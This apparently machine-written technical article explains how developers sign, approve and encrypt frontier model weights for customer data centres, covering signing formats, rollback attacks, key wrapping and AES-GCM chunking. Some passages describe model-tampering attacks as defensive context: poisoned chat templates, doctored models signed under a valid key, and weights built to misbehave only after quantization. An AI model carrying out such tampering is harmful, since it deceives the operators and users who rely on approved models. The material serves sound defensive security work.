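# Secure distribution and device-bound decryption of frontier model weights

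## Why encrypted weights are sent to other people's machines, and the tools involved

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as large files. Anyone with the unencrypted files and enough computing power can run the model or alter it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, have therefore mostly kept the weights to themselves or shared them only with a few close partners, and sold access to the models over the internet.

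Secure distribution is the set of methods a developer uses to send weights to machines that somebody else controls. The developer signs one exact release of the model, called a build, which consists of the weight files, the configuration, the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, and any compressed variant. It then encrypts the weight files and ships them. Before a key service releases the decryption key, the receiving hardware must prove which chip it is and what software it has loaded. Device-bound decryption means that the service sends the key in a form only that device can use, so the files are unreadable on any other machine.

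### Why weights leave the developer's premises

Some customers have data they are not allowed to move. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that customers can run Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in their own data centres through AI Factories, dedicated computing that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs on the customer's site. OpenAI's models are coming to the same product, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). One interested customer is Akbank, a large Turkish bank. Its executive vice-president explains in Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) that strict local rules govern where the bank's systems and data must be located. It is unclear whether Akbank has started using the offer. Clubic reports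 that the bank is studying it, while Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) describes the bank as an early adopter already using it.

Other customers could legally send their data out but prefer not to. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs openly published models on its own air-gapped servers, which have no outside network connection. According to the same report, a large US utility dropped its plan to test an Anthropic model because Anthropic would not irrevocably promise to retain no data. So a developer that refuses to let its weights out loses customers, who settle for a weaker model or none.

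Governments and regulated industries also ask for sovereign clouds, which are computing services that stay within one country's borders and under its law. Google offers this through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs its Gemini models on the customer's premises. The air-gapped version, which is disconnected from outside networks, became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). According to Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, this version runs on hardware that Google supplies, while a connected version runs on the customer's own hardware. The latest Gemini Flash models were in preview on the connected version in April 2026. Google therefore gives up either its connection to the machines or its control over where they come from, but not both.

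The second current case is SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. Dell, the server maker, says in *Choice Without Compromise* that it is working with SpaceXAI to bring SpaceXAI's latest models on-premises. NVIDIA, whose chips the servers use, says in its report on Dell's May 2026 conference that its hardware will protect both the weights and the customer's data. Dell and NVIDIA were describing a plan rather than a product on sale.

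Developers also put weights on other people's machines when they run short of their own. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announces a deal that gives Anthropic access to Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic). Anthropic is taking all of the data centre's capacity, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports, and plans to use it for Claude subscribers. Claude's weights are therefore presumably in the memory of machines owned by a direct competitor.

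### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

A developer cannot disable a copied weight file, because the copy works without any further contact with the developer. The research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count is based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

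Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for a stolen copy to process more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024 and both costs have changed since, but only an enormous shift would close the gap. The thief also runs the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

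A contract may let the developer sue a customer who copies the weights, but according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract once the weights leave its data centre. Encryption is an attempt to provide such a means. It has to protect the weights before they are stolen, because cutting off a customer's key afterwards prevents future decryption but doesn't affect a plaintext copy that already exists.

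### A terabyte at twenty sites

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 1 terabyte (TB). The developer sends them to 20 customer sites, each with 64 eight-GPU servers, for a total of 1,280 servers and 10,240 GPUs. If every server runs a full copy and splits it evenly across its GPUs, each GPU holds 125 gigabytes of weights, and the servers together hold 1,280 decrypted copies while running.

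RAND regards the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, since a large file is harder to copy unnoticed. That is reasonable on the developer's own premises. If hardware caps the outbound link at one megabyte per second, copying out 1 TB takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and somebody may notice in that time. Over a 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary in a data centre, it takes 800 seconds. At a customer's site, the customer owns the link and can also remove a disk and carry it away.

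Encrypting the weights reduces what must be kept secret from a terabyte to a key, typically 32 bytes long. This mostly helps, because a chip can store the key in places that could never hold a terabyte. But a thief who already has the encrypted files needs to extract only the key, which is too small for any limit on network traffic to stop.

### Who wants what kept from whom

The developer wants the weights, and usually the code that runs them, hidden from everybody at the site.

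The data owner, such as a bank, wants to hide its prompts, the model's answers and any logs from the developer, and often from whoever runs the machines. In NVIDIA's reference architecture for such deployments, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code, while the data owner decides which inputs go in, where outputs go and what anyone may log.

The site operator has the building, the power and physical access to the servers. It wants to keep the developer out of its networks and away from its administrator passwords. It can also reasonably object to hosting a program it cannot inspect. The operator and data owner may be one organisation or two, and in practice the roles can be hard to separate. In an AI Factory, according to Clubic, the customer supplies space and electricity and AWS installs and manages the rest, including the chips. Business Quarter likewise lists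 power and cooling as the customer's part, though Wheatley writes that customers provide the hardware. If AWS does supply the hardware, it is the operator in most respects and still manages the system through an AWS cloud region elsewhere, but the customer controls physical access to the building.

The chip maker wants to keep its designs and manufacturing keys private. The developer and the data owner both rely on the chip maker to tell them which chips are genuine, and neither can check this independently.

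The approving body decides whether a build may be distributed. It could be a safety committee inside the developer, an outside auditor or a government agency. It has few secrets besides its signing key and perhaps its unpublished tests. The developer's release engineers must not have access to that key, or they could approve their own work.

Most products on the market are designed to protect the data owner. The "zero operator access" that Wheatley describes in AWS's Nitro v7 hardware prevents AWS and Anthropic from accessing the customer's data. Preventing the customer from accessing Anthropic's weights is a separate and harder problem, because the customer has physical access to the machine. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing environments, released an open standard intended to address this problem. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Help Net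 Security that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A site can therefore check a terabyte of weights against a 32-byte hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who swaps the file can also swap the hash published beside it.

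A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key. For a model, the message is a manifest that lists the build's files and the hash of each, so a single signature covers all of them.

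The person checking still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that ties a public key to a named party or device. The authority's own key may have a certificate signed with another key, and so on up to a root key that the checker has to trust from the start. For a chip, the root key belongs to the manufacturer. The hardware root of trust consists of that key and the component inside the chip that protects the chip's secrets.

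Encryption can be symmetric or public-key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If W stands for the weights and K for the model key, the developer computes the ciphertext C = E(K, W), and a server with K recovers W = D(K, C). This is fast enough for terabyte files, but the developer has to get K to 1,280 servers without anyone at the 20 sites reading it on the way. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anybody can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is slow and suits only short messages, so the developer uses it to encrypt K rather than W. Engineers call this key wrapping. The developer can then send every server the same encrypted terabyte, along with a small wrapped key specific to that server.

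Private keys can be kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without exporting them. If the HSM works as intended, an intruder cannot copy a key out of it, but an intruder with a valid login may still be able to use it to sign or decrypt data, which for many purposes is as bad as stealing the key.

Encrypting weights on disk and on the network does not protect them while a model runs. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that companies have long encrypted data in both places, but that a prompt sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it. The weights are also unencrypted in memory during this time. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hides its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. A confidential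 virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual computer inside a TEE. The industry calls this field confidential computing.

Over a network, a program that imitates a TEE can look the same as a real one, so the server must prove what it is through attestation. The chip uses a private attestation key to sign a statement of what it is, along with hashes of the software it has loaded, called measurements. A key broker, the service that holds the model key, releases it only if the measurements match a list of approved reference values. A match shows that the expected software is running, but that software may still have bugs. Attestation also depends on the attestation key staying secret. Help Net Security reports that the check cannot distinguish a legitimate key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

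### Origin, approval and secrecy

People often run together three things that these tools do separately, and the mistakes that follow are practical ones.

A developer's signature shows the files' origin, meaning who made them. But a developer may sign many builds in a week, including experimental ones and one that later fails a safety test, and all of those signatures stay valid permanently. A server that accepts anything with the developer's signature will accept the failed build too.

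Approval is a decision about one exact build, for a particular use and perhaps for a limited time. It also requires a signature, but on a statement that records the decision, preferably made with a key that the release team does not control. If the developer later compresses the weights to run faster, the files and their hashes change, and the old approval no longer covers them. A signature can't show whether the compressed model behaves differently, so that has to be tested.

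Only encryption keeps the weights secret. Publishers of open models can sign their files so that users can detect tampering, but anyone can still read the weights. Successful decryption, in turn, does not show that the contents are legitimate. Because a device's public key is public, an attacker can generate a new model key, encrypt a doctored model under it, and wrap that key for the device, which will then decrypt the model correctly. Modern symmetric ciphers do detect tampering, but only in the sense that they show the ciphertext came from somebody who had K, and 1,280 servers in the example fleet have it.

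A server therefore needs to check both the developer's and the approver's signatures before it loads anything. The check needs to run inside the TEE, where the site operator cannot skip it.

### Which attackers, and how strong a defence

Whether all this is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 study, based on interviews with about thirty security and AI specialists, sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each. The last column of the table lists some of the protections for weights that RAND introduces at each level.

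| Attacker class (RAND, 2024) | Who it includes | Level meant to stop it | Protections for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Best-effort encryption |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | SL2 | Encryption in transit; all keys in a key management system |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 | Central storage; access only through interfaces that hinder copying |
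| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | Fully isolated network; no recovery route for lost keys |

The definitions become more cautious at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and called confidential computing promising but not ready for production. The specialists agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

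RAND considered on-premises deployment, but some of its advice is hard to follow there. At SL2 it asks developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems, but the example fleet spreads them over 1,280 systems. Some of the specialists wanted to limit authorised access to the low tens of people, but 20 sites could easily have more technicians than that with keys to the server rooms. Device-bound decryption restores some of this centralisation by letting the developer control who can decrypt the weights even when it no longer controls who has the files.

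The classes also change in meaning at a customer's site. An insider in OC3 is ordinarily a disgruntled employee of the developer, but there it can be anyone the customer employs, including people the developer cannot vet. Sovereign clouds affect the higher classes too, because a government that hosts the weights in its own data centre does not need to break in. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that has to work in secret, though it warns that developers have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

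## Signing an approved model build

A server has to check two signatures, the developer's and the approver's, and good tools already exist for the first. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every model in NGC, its public catalogue (NVIDIA, *Model Signature Verification*). Anyone can download these models, but the format works equally well for secret weights.

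### Freezing, hashing and signing

The developer first freezes the build so that nobody changes a file between testing and release. The build must include the small files as well as the weights. Most models come with a chat template, a short text file that controls how the software formats a conversation before passing it to the model. Somebody who edits the template can change how the model behaves without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through such files, which succeeds because publishers often sign the weights but leave templates and metadata open to later edits. Signing the whole build and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack.

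Next, the signing software hashes each file. SHA-256 processes its input in order, so computing one hash can use only one processor core. The software can split a large file into shards and hash them on many cores at once. With 1 GB shards, the one-terabyte example model needs 1,000 hashes, which take up 32 kilobytes. With 1 MB shards, it needs a million hashes, which take up at least 32 megabytes. Schrock (2025), a contributor to the project, gave 1 MB as the default shard size in February 2025.

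The manifest lists each file's path and hash. The signer puts the manifest into a standard statement, signs the statement, and stores the result as a separate file beside the model, so the weight files don't change.

The verifier has to compare the whole manifest with the whole directory, including any extra files. According to a note in the project's code history, *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, software that only looks up each file's hash in the manifest can miss a deleted file or two files with swapped names. By default, the signing library ignores files belonging to Git, a version-control system. This is convenient, but every such exception lets an attacker add files that the signature doesn't cover.

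### Sigstore, certificates and keys

OMS doesn't specify how signers prove their identity. Its developers recommend Sigstore, a set of public services for signing software. In the procedure described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, an engineer or an automated build job logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a key to that login and lasts just long enough to sign one model, so the signer has no long-lived key to lose. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in an append-only public log.

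Whoever verifies the signature must specify which identity they expect. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to check for a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service. Without that step, a valid signature would prove only that someone with an account had signed the model. IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

The log helps expose an insider who signs a doctored model in the company's name. Google says it also stops an attacker from giving different users different versions of a model unnoticed. But the log doesn't block a doctored model, whose signature stays valid until someone at the company reads the log and acts, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it. Practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) valued being able to audit signatures this way, though six also cited the log's constraints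 as a difficulty.

Competitors could also learn from a public log when a developer of secret models signed a release, and an air-gapped site cannot reach the log. Proof that the log contains the entry travels with the model, so an offline check seems possible in principle, but Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, has air-gapped sites use keys or certificates instead. Sigstore's tools also work with a private instance, which keeps the log inside a company or a group of companies.

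| Method | What the signer needs | What each server must hold | Main drawback for secret models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore identity | A login and a short-lived certificate | Sigstore's root keys and the expected identity | Public record of releases; awkward offline |
| Private CA certificate | A signing key and a certificate from the developer's CA | The CA's root certificate | The developer has to run a CA |
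| Bare key pair | A signing key | The matching public key | A new key means updating every server |

An HSM can hold the signing key in either of the last two rows, and the OMS software can work with one directly.

For the example fleet, the best choice is probably a private CA, with the signing keys in HSMs and a private log that an outside party also copies. Each of the 1,280 servers then needs only one root certificate, and the developer can replace a signing key without updating the servers. This setup doesn't protect against someone who steals the signing key or breaks into the CA.

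### Checking at download and again at load

The 20 sites will mostly fetch the terabyte from a nearby mirror, which might be a cloud storage bucket or, at an air-gapped site, a disk on the customer's network. Whoever controls the mirror can replace anything on it, so the check cannot depend on hashes or keys stored there. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, solves this by installing the root public keys on each client in advance. Clients can then reject a false build, although whoever controls the mirror can still withhold the real one.

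Once a copy's signature has been verified, it doesn't matter where the copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) treats this as a gap in Sigstore, because a file uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both and the user cannot tell which one supplied it. For a developer with 20 mirrors, this is mostly an advantage, because a correct copy is equally good from any of them.

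Servers also have to treat a missing signature as a failure. Kliukovkin proposed a check for KServe, a widely used platform for running models, that prevents a model from starting if the signature is absent or the checking program crashes. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could get around the check by deleting the signature. With the check, the same attacker can keep the model from starting at all, a drawback Kliukovkin accepts. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published it in July 2026. Existing products are often less strict. NVIDIA's NIM, a packaged system for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads but leaves the signature check to the user.

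A signature check at download can't detect changes made later, while the files sit on a disk for months. In Kliukovkin's design, another program with access to the same storage could alter the weights after the check, and restarting only the model server doesn't trigger a new check. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time anyone uses the model. At a customer's site, the customer owns the disk, so the developer can rely only on the check at load, inside the TEE. The check at download mainly lets the operator find out early if a terabyte of files arrived damaged. The developer can sign hashes of both the encrypted and the plaintext files, so that the site can check its download without the decryption key.

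Hashing a terabyte is fairly quick. A measurement posted on the bug tracker of the Python programming language put SHA-256 at 1,816 MB per second on one thread of a recent laptop. At that speed:

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1,816 MB/s ≈ 551 seconds, or just over nine minutes.

BLAKE3, a newer hash function that can use a processor's parallel instructions, reached 8,754 MB per second on the same laptop, which would cut the time to about 114 seconds. Eight cores running SHA-256 on separate shards would take about 69 seconds if the disks could supply 14.5 GB per second.

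Disks are often slow enough that it matters when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin took 37 minutes to download 140 GB onto a machine with a slow disk. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the time, but reading it all again afterwards to hash it added 53 per cent. A second pass over a terabyte on the same disk would take about 2.4 hours. The server can also hash the weights as it loads them, since it has to read every byte anyway.

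Some servers copy weights from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU that would otherwise hash them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing onto the GPU. It divides the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. But the largest model they tested was 8.6 GB, less than a hundredth the size of the example.

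### The approver's signature

Kliukovkin points out that the developer's old signatures stay valid, so an attacker who controls the storage can mount a rollback attack by substituting an older signed version, perhaps one with a known flaw. The approver's counter-signature can prevent this if it covers more than the files' hashes.

The approver issues its own statement about the build's root hash, a single hash computed from the whole manifest. ralphbean, in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, proposes a similar arrangement for OMS, in which separately signed statements about the root hash travel with the model. The developer can sign on the day it freezes the build, and the approver can add its statement weeks later without disturbing the first signature. In the example, the statement might contain the following:

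| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Build | Root hash of the manifest |
| Version | 8 |
| Permitted use | Answering queries at sites 1 to 20; no fine-tuning |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 |
| Signatures required | Any three of the approver's five keys |

When OpenSSF introduced OMS, it had reserved a place for custom fields like these but didn't yet support them, so an approver would have to define its own statement. The server's rule is then to load a build only if:

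1. the root hash it computes from the files matches the one in both signed statements;
2. the developer's signature is valid;
3. at least three of the approver's signatures are valid;
4. the version is no lower than the highest the server has accepted;
5. the approval has not expired; and
6. the statement permits the requested use.

Suppose users find a way to make version 7 give dangerous answers, and version 8 fixes the problem. One site's operator prefers version 7 and restores it from a backup. Both of version 7's signatures are still valid, and its approval may not expire for weeks. The server rejects it under the fourth condition because the server has already accepted version 8.

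This works only if the operator cannot also reset the server's record of the highest version to an earlier value, so an ordinary file on disk is not enough. Either the server needs a hardware counter that only goes up, or the key broker has to withhold version 7's key. A newly installed server has no record of version 8, so it depends on the broker or the expiry date to block version 7.

The expiry date also limits a freeze attack, in which the operator keeps news of version 8 from reaching a server. The Update Framework's *Security* recommends as a general principle that trust expire unless renewed. But expiry requires a clock that the operator can't turn back. The framework has an automated service that regularly signs a fresh timestamp. Somebody would have to carry these timestamps into an air-gapped site, perhaps weekly.

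The version number is attached to the approval, not the weights, so if version 8 turns out worse than version 7, the approver can approve version 7's files again as version 9. The numbering also creates a small risk that somebody with enough of the approver's keys could approve a build with an enormous version number, after which the servers would reject every genuine release.

Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, is a precedent for splitting the two decisions. It keeps signed software images in one repository and uses a second to specify which image a particular vehicle should install.

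### When a customer changes the weights

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, so the existing signatures don't cover the resulting files. The customer could sign these files, but that would only show who made them. To show that the files came from the approved weights, somebody has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often outsiders could repeat the quantization, using 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own machines. None of the repositories recorded all the inputs needed. This result was nearly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the software environment in which a model was quantized.

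In a second, more informative test, they followed the published descriptions from four repositories that disclosed more than most, and failed to reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format. After supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Poor record-keeping seems to be most of the problem. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

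Even a perfect reproduction does not show that the quantized model is safe. An attacker can construct weights that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. The check still passes because the quantization was done correctly. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, cites a success rate of 88.7 per cent for such attacks. Sharif's proposal, an individual draft that expired on 2 October 2026, would require whoever quantizes the model to sign a record that links the new file to its source and gives the size of the errors in each layer. Liu and Tsai doubt that error limits are enough, because a small, well-placed edit evaded the statistical test they tried. The approver therefore has to test each quantized variant as a separate build.

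Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data, is harder to handle because its purpose is to change the model's behaviour. Gan and Ghodsi's software can hash each layer separately, so an auditor can see which layers the customer left unchanged. This record is useful, but changing a few layers can be enough to alter how a model behaves.

Device-bound decryption gives the developer more control over both cases. The customer never has the plaintext weights, so it can quantize or fine-tune the model only with a developer-supplied tool that runs inside the TEE. The tool could block the export of a modified build until the approver had signed it.

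### Whether the hardware refuses unsigned builds

A signature controls distribution only if the machine will not run unsigned builds. Modern data-centre GPUs require the manufacturer's signature on firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip. But they treat weights as ordinary data and process them whether or not they are signed.

No accelerator on sale appears to check the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed an on-chip licence check for code and weights as an open research question. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) left licences for specific weights to future work. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), full governance by the chip itself is not yet available for most hardware. None of these papers surveyed manufacturers' products, so they could have missed an obscure feature, but a working version would probably have attracted attention.

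For now, software has to block models that fail the signature check. Red Hat, a software company, ships a tool that can check a model's OMS signature before the program using the model starts. However, the administrator of the machines decides where to apply the tool, and at a customer's site the administrator works for the customer. Device-bound decryption avoids this problem because the broker withholds the key if an operator removes the check from the TEE, so the files stay encrypted.

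Signatures can control a developer's own encrypted builds on today's hardware, but only the chip could restrict what else the machines run. Each site in the example has 512 GPUs, and its operator can restart them with ordinary software and run any openly published model, or a plaintext copy of the developer's model stolen elsewhere.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that enforces rules on the chip. The processor could require a current licence for certain computations, or allow a model to run only with particular safeguards. It could also require weights to be encrypted before they leave the device, so that only specified other devices could decrypt them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports the idea but calls these devices conceptual.

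The off-switch proposal would instead spread thousands of small security blocks through the chip to stop it from working without authorisation. Each authorisation would require the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which operators of air-gapped sites may not like. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses regulator-issued licences that expire after a set amount of computation. These last two schemes limit whether and how much a chip can compute, but neither would distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one.

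Recognising a model is itself difficult. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because slightly changing one weight gives the file a new hash but leaves the model practically the same. A list of permitted models would work, but it would block every experiment that nobody had licensed in advance, and training produces new weights at every step. The chip would also have to identify which of the numbers passing through it are weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that users may disguise them, and that tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work face major technical challenges. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a judgement that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative". Even if engineers solved these problems, new chips take years to design and longer to replace those already in use.

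### Who should hold the approver's key

The simplest approver is a safety committee inside the developer, but its members work for the company that wants to sell the model, and the executives who set the release date may also set the members' pay. A public agency or an industry body would be more independent, and could compare models from several developers and keep tests that no developer had seen. An industry body would probably be quicker to set up than an agency, but its members would be competitors, with an interest in approving each other's models leniently and newcomers' models slowly.

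One objection is that an outside approver would have too much power. If every server checks for its signature, whoever controls the key can stop a hospital or a bank from updating its model and, once the current approval expires, from using the model at all. The usual reply is to divide the key among several parties, as proposals for hardware controls often do. How much this helps depends on how many of them must sign. If an approval needs m signatures out of n, it takes m corrupt parties to approve a bad build and n − m + 1 to block a good one. With three out of five, it takes three corrupt parties to do either. Requiring all five would make a bad approval very unlikely, but any single party could then block any approval.

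Jurisdiction is a problem because the 20 sites may be in several countries. A Turkish bank's regulator might object to an American agency deciding which model the bank can run. TUF lets the holder of a trusted role delegate part of its authority, so each country could have its own approver for its own sites. A local approver couldn't substitute a different model, because the server also requires the developer's signature. But it could approve a build that other countries had rejected, and the developer would then have to decide whether to release the key.

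Open-weight models raise the hardest objection. Anyone can download and run them, so there is no key to withhold, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. A developer can choose to encrypt its own model and have an outside body approve it without restricting users of open models. But if a chip ran only approved models, anyone who wanted to study or modify an open model on it would need permission first, including researchers looking for faults that the approver had missed. The case for an outside approver of encrypted builds is therefore much stronger than the case for building the approver's key into every chip.

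## Encrypting the weight files and wrapping the key for each device

Once the developer and the approver have signed a build, the developer can encrypt its weight files. The usual method is envelope encryption, which means encrypting the weights W once under the model key K and wrapping K separately for each server. If server i has the public key pkᵢ, it receives two things:

C = E(K, W), which is the same for every server

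Bᵢ = Wrap(pkᵢ, K), which only server i can open

Anyone may see Bᵢ, so the site can keep it on an ordinary disk beside the weights.

RSA-2048, a long-established public-key method, produces wrapped keys of 256 bytes. For the example fleet:

1,280 servers × 256 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

The wrapped keys accompany 1 TB of ciphertext. If the developer encrypted the weights separately for each server, it would have to store and send 1,280 TB. Encrypting the weights directly with RSA would be even less practical, because RSA-2048 with its standard padding accepts at most 190 bytes at a time. Each server would have to perform more than five billion slow decryptions before it could load the model.

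Adding a server later costs another 256 bytes, and the site can copy the ciphertext from the server in the next rack.

### Cutting the weights into chunks

AES-GCM is the standard choice for encrypting the weights. AES is a symmetric cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, and GCM is a way of applying it to longer messages. GCM encrypts a series of counter values with AES to produce a keystream of random-looking bytes. It then combines the keystream with the message using XOR, which flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1. GCM also computes an authentication tag, usually 16 bytes long, which lets the receiver detect any change to the ciphertext.

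GCM cannot encrypt a terabyte as a single message, so the data must be split into at least 15 messages that are encrypted separately. Each AES input is 128 bits. GCM normally uses 96 of them for a nonce, a number that must be different for every message under the same key, and the other 32 to count blocks. This limits a message to about 2³² blocks of 16 bytes. The exact maximum is 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or about 68.7 GB (Smith, 2017, *RFC Errata*).

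In practice the developer should use much smaller chunks. At 64 MiB per chunk, the model takes 14,902 chunks, and their tags add only 0.24 MB. The receiver should not use any of a chunk's plaintext until it has checked the tag, which requires reading the whole chunk. With 68.7 GB chunks, a server would have to hold that much unverified data. If one byte arrived damaged, the site would have to fetch the whole chunk again, which takes 55 seconds over a 10-gigabit link, compared with about a twentieth of a second for a 64 MiB chunk. Small chunks also let many processor cores decrypt at once, and let each GPU's share of the model load separately.

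Each tag covers only its own chunk, so an attacker who controls the storage could swap two chunks or delete the last one without invalidating any remaining tag. GCM also accepts associated data, which the tag covers but which stays unencrypted. If the developer puts the build's identifier, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks there, a server can detect when a chunk is out of place or missing, and the signed manifest provides a second check.

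The worst mistake with GCM is using the same key and nonce twice. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft guide for protocol designers, warn that this seriously damages both secrecy and tamper detection. Suppose the developer encrypts versions 7 and 8 of a model under one key and numbers the chunks from zero both times. The keystreams are then identical, and they cancel out when somebody combines the two ciphertexts:

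C₇ ⊕ C₈ = W₇ ⊕ W₈

Wherever a weight stayed the same, the result is zero, so an outsider can see which parts of the model changed. If version 7 was an openly published model that the developer then fine-tuned, the outsider already has W₇ and can calculate all of W₈. Generating a new model key for every build prevents this. The chunk number can then safely serve as the nonce within a build, which follows the draft's advice to generate nonces from a counter.

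Even with perfect nonces, encrypting more data under one key slowly weakens GCM. The draft bounds an attacker's chance of telling the ciphertext from random data at

(s + q + 1)² ÷ 2¹²⁹

where s is the number of 16-byte blocks and q the number of messages. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, keeps this chance below 2⁻⁶⁰, which would allow about 389 GB per key. At a terabyte the bound is about 2⁻⁵⁷, or 6 in a billion billion. This exceeds the TLS target by a factor of nearly seven, but it isn't a practical danger, since distinguishing ciphertext from noise is much easier than recovering weights from it. A developer who wants to meet the target anyway can divide the model among several keys, although Günther and colleagues require a different set of formulas for systems with many keys. Another option is ChaCha20-Poly1305, a cipher for which they give no comparable limit on volume.

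The size limits may eventually go away. The US standards agency NIST is revising GCM. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with 256-bit blocks and a 64-bit block counter, which could number far more blocks than a terabyte contains. As of June 2026, NIST had not yet written a draft. Developers would probably still split the weights into chunks, to avoid downloading a whole file again when part of it is damaged.

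### CryptoTensors

A weight file is already divided into tensors, the separate arrays of numbers that make up a model's layers. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these tensors as the chunks. Its format extends Safetensors, a widely used format for weights. A Safetensors file starts with a header listing each tensor's name, shape, data type and position, and the numbers follow. Software can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs.

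CryptoTensors keeps this arrangement and adds a layer to the envelope. The developer generates a random key for each tensor, encrypts the tensor with it, and then encrypts all these small keys under one master key, which plays the part of K. The encrypted tensors are exactly as long as the originals, so their positions in the file don't change. The header gains four fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
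| Keys | Where to obtain the master key and the public key for checking the signature |
| Encryption | For each tensor, its encrypted key and the nonces and tags |
| Policy | Conditions that the loading software and the key broker should check |
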